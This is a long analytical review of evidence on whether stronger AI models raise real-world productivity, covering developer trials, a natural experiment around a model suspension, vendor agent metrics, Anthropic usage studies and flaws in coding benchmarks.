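If developers withhold tasks from a trial, the measured time saving can fall even as the true saving rises. Suppose AI halves the time for 50 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 50. The true saving is 25%, but if the developer withholds 25 of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial will show 17%. The next year, a better model saves 80% of the time on those 50 tasks, but the developer now withholds 40 of them. The true saving is now 40%, but the trial shows 13%.

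METR found problems with the remaining tasks too. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers often worked on something else while they waited for agents, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so their times in the two conditions aren't for the same work.

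METR thinks the developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the true speed-up was larger than the trial showed, but it considers the data very weak evidence of how much larger. Developers didn't choose the suspension of Fable 5, so studying an event like that avoids some of these problems.

### Comparing two agents directly

One solution METR proposed in February was to give everyone the same task, which it did in a pilot in November. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. Participants were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason developers gave for refusing to take part.

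People with Fable 5 did in about 4.4 hours what people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The two models came out only four months apart, so this is a much larger gain than any in Merali's trials.

The task probably explains part of the difference. A timer shows immediately whether a change to the script has helped, whereas Merali's consultants had to judge the quality of a model's answer. Anthropic's similar speed-up test also showed very large gains between models. METR's pilot covers one task of this kind, and METR's notes get less review than its research posts.

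The speed-up also doesn't measure how much better the final script was. Suppose the script originally took an hour to run, and people with Opus 4.6 might have cut that to 12 minutes after 4.4 hours of work and to 11 minutes after eight. People with Fable 5 would have reached 11 minutes in 4.4 hours, saving 3.6 hours of work, but their script would have run only one minute faster than the Opus 4.6 version at that point. The saving would matter a lot to a researcher who needed the 11-minute version but hardly at all to one who would have stopped at 12.

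Merali plans to run regular comparisons across several professions in a project called ECONbench. A standing panel of consultants, data analysts, lawyers and financial analysts would complete standard tasks whenever a major model comes out. Merali also plans trials on machine-learning and scientific work that takes several days. The panel members will get better at the tasks and at using AI, which could be mistaken for progress in the models. To separate the two, Merali would need to keep randomly assigning some members to older models. Members would also need to use agents rather than a chat window for the results to apply to agents.

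## Do developers finish more work after switching to a stronger model?

Developers in METR's trials could avoid working without AI by withholding tasks or declining to take part, but users of Claude Fable 5 had no choice about losing access to it. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June a US export-control directive cut off every customer for 19 days. Most users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software-engineering tasks, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

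In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) treated the suspension as a natural experiment, an event that changes people's circumstances regardless of what they want. The developers and their projects stayed the same while the model changed, so if Fable 5 had helped much, the developers should have finished less work without it.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Hua measured finished work by counting pull requests on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and merging it adds the change to the project. The merge rate is the share of pull requests merged within seven days of their creation. Claude Code can add a line naming the model it used, and Hua used this line to tell which model had helped with each change.

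Across all the pull requests that named either model on seven days in July and August, Hua found that the merge rate was 2.6 percentage points higher for Opus 4.8, the weaker model, than for Fable 5. When Hua compared pull requests by the same developer on the same project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was indistinguishable from zero. Much of the weaker model's apparent lead came from which developers used it and on which projects.

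To study the suspension, Hua followed 297 developers who used Fable 5 in its first three days. Their merge rate could have changed in June for reasons unrelated to the model, so she compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and not Fable 5, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose Fable 5 users merge 94% of their pull requests with the model and 91% without it, while the other developers' rate falls by two points over the same days. Losing Fable 5 would then account for only one of the three points. Hua made this comparison both for losing the model and for getting it back, and averaged the two results.

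Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the effect could be slightly negative, zero, or a few points. This figure understates the effect on pull requests that used Fable 5, because developers didn't use it for everything. It accounted for 82% of their Claude Code pull requests in the first three days, under 1% during the suspension, and only 27% in the two weeks after it came back. Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points for each pull request that used Fable 5 (−2.6 to +8.0).

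The evidence is limited despite the number of developers. Only 84 of the Fable 5 users opened a pull request with a Claude label during the suspension, and these labeled pull requests made up about 7% of the group's work. The rest don't show whether an agent wrote the code, or which one. Hua repeated the analysis on all the group's pull requests and got an estimate of +0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). But only 14% of them named Fable 5 before the suspension and 2% after it, so even a large benefit would have been hard to detect.

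### Five model upgrades

Hua also studied upgrades within Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet families, where developers chose whether to switch. She compared the pull requests each developer made with the old model in the week before a release to those they made with the new model in the week after. Her main analysis pools five upgrades, covering 1,208 developers and 15,442 pull requests.

| Upgrade in 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro score | Developers who switched | Change in merge rate, in points (95% interval) |
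|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 to 4.7, April | 53.4% to 64.3% | 115 | −4.1 (−9.7 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.7 to 4.8, May | 64.3% to 69.2% | 113 | −0.1 (−1.9 to +1.6) |
| Opus 4.8 to 5, July | 69.2% to 79.2% | 404 | −0.8 (−2.3 to +0.7) |
| Opus 5 to 5.5, September | 79.2% to 89.9% | 458 | −1.7 (−5.9 to +2.6) |
| Sonnet 5 to 5.5, September | 63.2% to 81.3% | 118 | −3.5 (−7.8 to +0.9) |
| All five | | 1,208 | −0.9 (−1.9 to +0.2) |

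Five negative estimates don't mean the new models were worse. Merge rates also fell slightly among developers who didn't switch, and a fault in Claude Code affected the week after the April release. Hua left out three other upgrades because too few of the developers who switched met her criteria or because she had already looked at the data. All three had positive estimates, but including them changes the pooled figure only to −0.4 (−1.4 to +0.6).

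Some work also carried over from one model to the next. Hua checked the code changes behind a sample of merged pull requests and found that 43% of those opened after an upgrade named a second model, compared with 31% of those opened before. This overlap would make any difference between the models look smaller.

The merge rate doesn't measure how many pull requests developers finished, so Hua also counted how many they merged each week. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more than those who stayed on another model, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. That isn't a clear increase, but the interval includes gains that would matter over a year. Opus had five upgrades between February and September 2026. If each one raised output by 2.4%, the total gain would be 13%. At 10.2% each, it would be 63%. The title of Hua's paper therefore goes further than this result, which is consistent with either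 no progress or fairly rapid progress.

A week may also be too short for developers to learn what a new model can do. A developer who stopped giving an agent a certain kind of task because the old model kept failing at it might not try again for a month.

### How much could the merge rate have risen?

In the week before they upgraded to a stronger model, developers already merged 94.5% of their pull requests within seven days, so the upgrade could have raised that rate by at most 5.5 percentage points.

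A realistic improvement would add much less. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 failed 20.0% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 failed 30.8%, so the stronger model had about a third fewer failures. If a new model also cut unmerged pull requests by a third, the merge rate would rise by 1.8 points. Few people would notice that rise on a chart, even though failures would have fallen by the same proportion as on the benchmark.

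The suspension result is compatible with an improvement of this size, and so with the benchmark lead carrying over fully to real work. During the suspension, about 8% of all pull requests by Fable 5 users were still unmerged after seven days. Merging a third of those in time would add 2.7 points, and the result's interval extends to 4.3 points. Hua's estimate for pull requests that used Fable 5 is also 2.7 points, but the interval is so wide that the match is probably luck.

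The upgrades are stronger evidence against a benefit because their pooled interval ends at +0.2 points, which excludes a gain of 1.8 points. Subtracting the change among developers who didn't switch widens the interval to −3.1 to +0.9, which still excludes that gain. However, these estimates give more weight to developers who open many pull requests. When Hua weighted every developer equally, the estimate was 0.0, with an interval from −2.5 to +2.5, so the typical developer could still have gained 1.8 points.

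In response to the ceiling problem, Hua argues that other measures had more room to rise and didn't. Developers merged only about three-quarters of their pull requests within an hour of opening them, and this share didn't change after the upgrades (0.0 points, −1.9 to +1.8), a fairly precise result. The merge rate also didn't clearly improve among developers who had left at least one pull request unmerged the week before (−1.3 points, −6.9 to +4.3), but that estimate is too imprecise to settle much.

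### Who decides that the work is finished?

In Hua's data, a merge is weak evidence of code quality because developers usually merged their own changes. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension analysis, the author had merged 95% of those that were merged, and 90% had no approval from any other account. The typical wait between opening and merging was under half an hour.

Hua also looked for signs of better quality in automatic checks and reversals of merged changes. GitHub can run automatic checks on a pull request, such as tests of the code, and 19% of the pull requests that ran checks failed at least one. After the upgrades, this share changed by +0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0). Reversals were too rare to be informative. Developers who used Fable 5 undid 0.3% of merged pull requests within 30 days, with no difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8.

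None of these measures includes how long the work took. Developers usually open a pull request once the code is nearly ready, so attempts abandoned earlier don't appear in the data. If Opus 4.8 needs five rounds of correction and Fable 5 needs one, both can still end in a merged pull request. The weekly count would rise if the developer spent the time saved writing more code, but not if they spent it in meetings. METR's pilot with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 did measure working time, but only on one research task.

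Hua's explanation is that developers mostly delegate work the older model could already do. She cites a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, published in December 2025, in which more than half said they could fully hand over only 0–20% of their work. They mostly gave Claude tasks that were easy to check and where mistakes would do little harm. A stronger model has little room to do better on such tasks. Hua also suspects that SWE-Bench Pro doesn't represent everyday work very well.

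The explanation fits the high merge rates, and Hua found no sign that people gave the new models harder work. Pull request descriptions didn't get longer, and the share of new features stayed about the same relative to developers who didn't switch. But these are crude measures of difficulty. The survey also predates all the models in the table, and people may have become more willing to delegate difficult tasks since then.

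A stronger model might help most with tasks that developers currently keep for themselves. If so, its benefit would depend on how quickly they change their habits, and a study of the first week would miss most of it. Hua argues that only a randomised trial could measure harder tasks and time saved, but points out that developers in trials know they are being watched, don't always use the tool they are given, and often work on set tasks instead of their own.

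### Larger gains over working without AI

Three studies of how much code developers produce found far bigger effects than Hua did. They can't contradict her result, because they compare using a tool with not using one. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied engineers at Microsoft. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company for 28 months. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub.

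| Study | What it compared | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Hua, suspension | Fable 5 with mostly Opus 4.8 | Merge rate +1.4 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Hua, upgrades | A newer model with an older one | Merge rate −0.9 points and weekly merged work +2.4%, neither distinguishable from zero |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | Command-line agents with other AI tools or none | Merged pull requests +24% |
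| He and colleagues | The same developers before and after they started using AI | Pull requests 1.46 times as high |
| Demirer and colleagues | Users of three kinds of AI tool with similar developers a year earlier | Code changes +180%, software releases +30% |

In early 2026, Microsoft gave many of its engineers access to Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that developers control by typing commands. Adopters merged 24% more pull requests (14.5% to 33.7%) than Murphy-Hill and colleagues predicted they would have without the agents, based on the output of engineers who used neither. Most engineers could already use Copilot inside their code editor, so the gain reflects adding a more capable kind of tool.

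The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in early February, but the study doesn't break down results by model, so we can't tell whether the release helped. In a separate comparison of weeks with and without the tools, engineers merged 25% more in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. However, people may use an agent more in weeks when they have more coding to do. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced their work.

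In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied asked its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise would have happened without AI or came from company-wide changes. After adjusting for both, He and colleagues estimated a gain of 46% for a developer with typical use. Two stricter methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero.

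Engineers merged more than twice as many pull requests as before, and they didn't simply split their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. But the merge rate fell from 91% to 85%. A company tracking only the merge rate, as in Hua's main analysis, would have concluded that things were getting worse.

He and colleagues found that output rose by about 12% when someone started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. People may take months to learn to use agents well, in which case Hua's one-week windows are too short. But newer models, including Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, also came out during those months and could explain the growth. He and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by looking for jumps in output after each release. As a check, they added a fake release in August 2025, when none of the models they were tracking came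 out, and it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The data therefore can't show how much of the growth came from better models.

Monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856, while pull requests rose 1.7-fold. Each human reviewer's workload doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and automated reviewers took over much of the work.

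Human review is also central to Demirer and colleagues' explanation of their results. They studied agents that work alongside a developer, agents that work on their own, and autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types. Together the three raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of code changes, by 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects, and releases of finished software rose by 30%. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the study didn't estimate an effect on releases for agents working on their own, because those agents can't release software directly.

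These are successive kinds of tool, so the growing effects don't show how much a stronger model contributed. Demirer and colleagues report that the effects over time follow the timing of major model launches, which suggests that models matter, but new features and changes in who adopted the tools could also have contributed.

Their model of software production shows how a large gain in writing code can become a small gain in finished software. At each stage, people combine the output of the previous stage with their own effort, for example by reviewing code. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

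G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how strongly a stage's output responds to a small increase in output from the stage before, and σ measures how easily that extra output can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. The stage after that would reduce the gain further.

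On these assumptions, most of the benefit to the next stage comes from the first doubling. A developer who already has a good coding agent would finish little more software with one that only wrote code faster. To make a bigger difference, a stronger model would have to produce code that needs less review, or do some of the reviewing, testing and releasing itself.

Even released software may go unused. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025 in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. But total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them.

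## What do the records of deployed agents show across model generations?

Hua's upgrade study covered only a week on either side of each release, but companies that sell agents have much longer records. Several publish figures that have risen over time, such as the share of customer questions an agent resolves, the share of an agent's code that customers merge, and how long an agent works before it stops.

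However, none of these series isolates the model's contribution. Companies change the model, the harness and the instructions over the same months, while customers learn what the agent can do and new customers join. The records can show that a deployed agent's results are improving, but they give only limited evidence of the cause.

### Customer service

Intercom sells Fin, an agent that answers support questions for other companies' customers. *Meet Fin 2*, Intercom's launch announcement for the second version, reported that Fin resolved an average of 51% of the conversations it was involved in. Intercom put the average at 54% in April 2025 and said it had reached 67%, across more than 7,000 support teams, by around March 2026.

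That is a rise of 13 points in about 11 months, and Intercom's own chart shows a gain of about one point every month. Few benchmark series are that smooth. Intercom says Fin was also handling more complex questions over time. If so, the average would understate its progress.

Better models probably account for only part of the rise. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Customer Service Revolution*, a podcast episode with Eoghan McCabe and Fergal Reid of Intercom, reports a gain of 30 percentage points since Fin's launch. The host credits most of it to context engineering, which means improving what the model sees before it answers. Intercom repeatedly adjusted Fin's instructions and how it searches for information, ranks the results and divides up the work. This is the host's summary, not a measurement. The two causes are hard to separate because better search results help more if the model can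 use them well.

Intercom's customers can raise the resolution rate themselves. *How Pupil Progress went from 55% to 75% Fin Resolution Rate* (Conor, 2025) describes a company that rewrote its help pages and had Fin answer customers first. Its resolution rate rose by about 20 points in two months, more than the average customer's rose in either the year before or the year after. If thousands of teams are making smaller changes like these at different times, the average would rise smoothly even without a change of model.

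The differences between customers are also larger than the change over time. Anthropic's *Intercom provides customer service tech that delivers up to 86% resolution rates* gives an average resolution rate of 51% for Fin running on Claude, and about 86% for the best customers. Intercom's *Transformation in action* reports that Fin resolves over 81% of the company's own support requests. Presumably some customers get easier questions, and some have better help pages.

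A resolution is also harder to define than a correct answer on a benchmark. A customer who stops replying may have solved the problem or given up, and the operator must decide how to count that conversation. Intercom has a financial interest in the count because it ties its revenue to resolutions. It argues that this gives it the same incentives as its customers.

The resolution rate can change even when the definition of a resolution doesn't, if the company changes which conversations it counts. Sher explains in *Update to Fin performance metrics* that Intercom stopped counting Fin as involved in conversations where it had no opportunity to answer. Suppose Fin was involved in 800 of 1,000 conversations and resolved 400, a rate of 50%. If Intercom excludes 80 conversations in which Fin couldn't answer, the rate rises to 400 out of 720, or 56%, although Fin resolved no more conversations.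 The automation rate, here the share of all conversations that Fin resolves, stays at 40%. It is therefore a better measure to follow over time, though it still doesn't separate the model's effect from other factors.

### Coding agents

Cognition sells Devin, an agent that companies delegate programming tasks to. According to Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025), customers merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier, so the share they didn't merge fell by half. The merge rate had much more room to improve than in Hua's study, where developers already merged nearly all their pull requests.

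Cognition says the rise came partly from Devin getting much better at understanding large codebases. It doesn't say which models Devin used in either year, or how much of the rise came from them.

Customers may also have become better at choosing tasks for Devin. Cognition says Devin does best on tasks that have clear requirements and checkable results and would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It usually does worse if people add instructions after it has started, so engineers have to learn to define the work in advance.

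This kind of learning can have a large effect on the merge rate. Suppose customers merge 80% of Devin's pull requests on well-defined tasks and 20% on vague ones. If a quarter of the tasks are well defined, they merge 35% overall. If 78% are well defined, they merge 67%. The merge rate nearly doubles without any improvement in the agent. Customers' choices are unlikely to explain the whole rise, but we can't tell from Cognition's two percentages how much of it they explain.

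Amplifying, which tracks coding agents' activity on public GitHub projects, provides a partial outside check.

| Devin on public GitHub | 22 June to 16 August 2026 | 24 August to 18 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 63,599 | 83,590 |
| Merged | 38,374 | 58,822 |
| Merge rate | 60.3% | 70.4% |

Devin's rate in summer 2026 was lower than the 67% that Cognition had reported the previous November. That doesn't mean Devin got worse, because many of Cognition's customers keep their code private. The rise of 10 points in about two months is too large to be ordinary sampling error with this many pull requests, but the users had changed too. Amplifying's earlier sample of recent pull requests came from 1,756 people who had opened about seven each, while the later one came from 1,220 people who had opened about ten each. A few heavy users with well-organised projects could raise the rate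 considerably.

The merge rate also depends on what the vendor counts. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* counts a session that produced pull requests as productive if someone merged at least one of them. If Devin opens three pull requests in a session and the customer merges one, the session counts as productive, although the merge rate is 33%. Cognition uses this measure to estimate how much work Devin saved, but the percentage of productive sessions isn't comparable to the percentage of pull requests merged.

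### How long Claude Code works without stopping

Another possible sign of progress is that people let agents work alone for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured the length of Claude Code's turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

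Anthropic argues that better models weren't the only cause of the longer turns, because turn length rose smoothly across model releases. If it depended only on the model's ability, it should have jumped with each release. Anthropic suggests that experienced users also came to trust the agent more and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product improved.

The smoothness of the rise mainly rules out a large, immediate effect from a better model. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November, during the rise, and a better model can also produce a smooth curve if people take several weeks to switch to it and think of longer tasks to try.

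Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of their sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

But this comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out in February 2026. Anyone with 750 sessions had therefore used Claude Code very heavily for up to five months. These people may have been more willing to delegate from the start. They also did their later sessions with newer models, so trust, use and model quality all increased together.

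After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. One of Anthropic's explanations is that the number of Claude Code users had doubled by mid-February. If the new users took as many turns as existing users but no long ones, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of existing users' turns, so the published figure would fall even if existing users changed nothing.

The newsletter Latent Space says the same chart shows a rebound when Opus 4.6 came out. That would suggest that releases matter, but one rebound is weak evidence, especially since the model had been available for less than two weeks when Anthropic published the study and the chart shows seven-day averages.

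A longer turn isn't always a sign of a better agent. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as fast, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on producing text would take 18 minutes. Claude stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. If a new model asked a useful question after ten minutes where the old one worked for an hour on the wrong problem, a chart of turn length would show less autonomy.

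Anthropic concludes that people give agents less freedom than the models could handle. It cites METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 can complete tasks that take people nearly five hours, but warns that this estimate isn't directly comparable to the length of an agent's turn. An agent might finish a five-hour human task in 40 minutes, so an agent working for a 42-minute turn could already be using all the ability METR measured.

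The figures from Anthropic's staff are more persuasive because they include success rates. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The higher success rate makes it less likely that staff intervened less simply because they trusted the agent too much. But staff also had four more months to learn how to use it, and the product changed, so better models may not explain all of the improvement.

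Outside Anthropic, close supervision seems to have been normal. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that agents in production tend to be simple and that people supervise them. In Anthropic's data on business and developer use, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of the actions that agents took with tools. Claude classified the actions and tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true share is probably lower.

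### Success on longer tasks

Anthropic (2026) applied METR's idea of a time horizon to real use in the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It sampled a million conversations from the Claude.ai chat service and a million requests sent through its API, which businesses and developers use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic then used Claude to judge whether Claude had succeeded at each task and to estimate how long a person would have needed.

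Through the API, the success rate fell from about 60% on tasks of less than an hour to 45% on tasks of five hours or more, reaching 50% at 3.5 hours. The overall drop is about 0.6 in log-odds. If the longer tasks were roughly ten times as long as the shorter ones, the drop per tenfold increase in length lies between the 0.27 that Mertens and colleagues found for office tasks and the 1.08 they found for METR's tasks.

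On Claude.ai the success rate fell much more slowly as tasks got longer, and Anthropic's fitted line would reach 50% only at about 19 hours. Users can correct Claude after each reply and divide a long task into shorter ones. With the API, Anthropic could see only a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer session. The gap between 3.5 and 19 hours is therefore due more to how people used Claude, and how much of the work Anthropic could see, than to the models.

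The data are from November 2025, just before Opus 4.5 came out. The API figure was higher than METR's estimate for Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, which was about two hours. This could be true even if real work is harder than a test, because users can avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail, while METR gives every model the same tasks.

Because of this, Anthropic warns that better models might not improve the curve. Suppose users give a model 100 tasks and it completes 70. The next model completes 80 of the same tasks, so users add 100 harder ones, and it completes 40 of those. The success rate has fallen from 70% to 60%, but the number of completed tasks has risen from 70 to 120.

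The average task on Claude.ai became slightly easier after Opus 4.5 came out. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) compared November 2025 with February 2026 and found that the estimated time a person would need for a task had fallen by about two minutes. The share of personal conversations had risen from 35% to 42%, partly because more casual users were joining. Programmers were also moving their work from the chat service to Claude Code. Any rise in the success rate between these two months would therefore have been measured on a different mix of users and tasks.

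### Estimating time saved from conversations

Anthropic has also tried to estimate how much time Claude saves. For an earlier study, Anthropic gave Claude 100,000 Claude.ai conversations and had it estimate how long each task took with AI and how long a professional would have needed without it. The time saved is

1 − (time with AI ÷ time without AI)

On average, Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and that AI cut the time by about 80%.

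These estimates leave out work that happens after the conversation. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with Claude, the saving is 80%. If the user then spends 30 minutes checking the answer, the total rises to 48 minutes and the saving falls to 47%. Anthropic notes that controlled trials have usually found smaller savings, of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in one case a loss of time.

Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded their actual hours. The model was given only the title and description of each task. The rank correlation between its estimates and the real times was 0.44 (1 would mean the order was exactly right), compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is fairly good, but Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. The test covered only software tasks, and only estimates of how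 long they take without AI.

Anthropic plans to track time savings as models improve, but it uses models to estimate those savings, and they are improving too. Sonnet 4.5's estimates matched the real times better than those of its predecessor, Sonnet 4. If Anthropic used each new model to assess conversations from the same period, the estimates could change just because the model making them had changed. It could avoid this by using one model to assess both old and new conversations.

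A change in how averages are calculated can also create an apparent trend. In the January edition, the average Claude.ai task would have taken a person 3.1 hours, more than twice as long as in the earlier study. Much of the difference is probably due to method, because the earlier study first took the median for each type of task, which reduces the influence of a few very long ones. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that people had started giving Claude tasks twice as long.

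The earlier study calculated that widespread use of current models could raise annual US productivity growth by 1.8 percentage points. When Anthropic accounted for failed tasks, the estimate fell to about 1.0.

### What changes when the model stays the same

Some of Anthropic's reports compare people who used the same model in different ways. These comparisons give some idea of how much factors other than the model can affect the results, but they can't measure what a better model adds.

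In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) had a classifier rate how much Claude decided for itself, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Claude Code sessions use the stronger Opus models more often (54% against 10%), but Claude Code was still 0.26 points higher among sessions that used the mid-range Sonnet models. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

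People who wrote a blog post in chat or Cowork typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times, while those who used Claude Code typically gave it one instruction. The product may not cause the whole difference, because people may have chosen Claude Code when they already wanted to delegate the work. Still, a company that moves its staff from a chat window to an agent while upgrading the model could easily give the model too much credit.

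Experience seems to matter less. In the March edition, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference was 4 points after Anthropic adjusted for the task, the model, the country and the type of use. People who found Claude unhelpful may have left before six months, which would exaggerate the benefit of experience. Even if experience explained the whole 4-point difference, replacing every new user with an experienced one would raise the success rate by far less than Devin's merge rate rose.

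Claude Code sessions also succeeded more often when the user knew more about the field, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The study counted a session as successful if there was verifiable evidence that the user had achieved their aim, such as code that passed its tests. On coding tasks, people in other occupations succeeded nearly as often as software engineers, so knowing what the program should do probably helped more than knowing how to write it.

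In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) followed the company's employees over time, as He and colleagues did with developers, and found that each person's output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company also closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. As with the developers, experience and newer models could both have contributed.

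By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Wilmers and colleagues found that people's attention had become the limit on what the agents could contribute. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

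## Why can a higher benchmark score fail to show up at work?

Claude Opus 5 scored 10 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, but Hua found no clear increase in merged work among developers who switched. Such a gap can come partly from users, who may bring a model's better answers down towards their own level or keep giving it tasks the old model could already do. A long job can also fail because of a single bad step. Some of the gap also comes from the benchmark, because a score depends on how researchers grade the work, which tasks they choose, and how much help and money they give the agent.

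### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the code and a description of a fault, and it succeeds if its change passes tests it can't see. In a real project, a maintainer (someone responsible for the code) reads the change before merging it.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 changes written by people that the projects had already merged. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones. To adjust for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%.

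Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Some changes were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the fault.

Claude Opus 4 also improved on its predecessor's test score by more than Sonnet 4.5 did, but a maintainer would probably have noticed Sonnet 4.5's improvement more. Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 problems, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its changes. Its gains were mostly on problems where the code now worked but was too poorly written to merge. Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on only three more problems than Opus 4, but its code was better.

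It's much less clear whether usable work improves more slowly than test scores. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had set a record, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

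Time horizons also depend heavily on the grader. Sonnet 4.5's horizon on these problems was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers. Both figures are rough because most of the problems take people a similar amount of time.

Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human author would normally revise a change after review, so METR doesn't claim the models were incapable of better work. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style complaints. Hua's merge rates wouldn't reflect weak first drafts if developers fixed them before opening a pull request.

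### Faulty and leaked tasks

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious faults in at least 59.4% of those problems.

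The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing a correct solution. One task was to make a program read type hints, which are notes in code about what kind of data it handles. The tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description, so working solutions that used any other name failed. Other tests checked for work that the description didn't include. For example, one description mentioned a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked fixes for two other bugs.

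The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500, which is more than the 5–10% that Epoch AI estimated. If those 82 were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, and this slow progress could partly reflect a lack of solvable problems.

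Some models solved problems that should have been nearly impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. In one case, its reasoning mentioned a setting that the problem description left out but the software's published release notes included. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the six-month rise. Older models may have solved some of them too, so leaked answers don't necessarily explain that rise.

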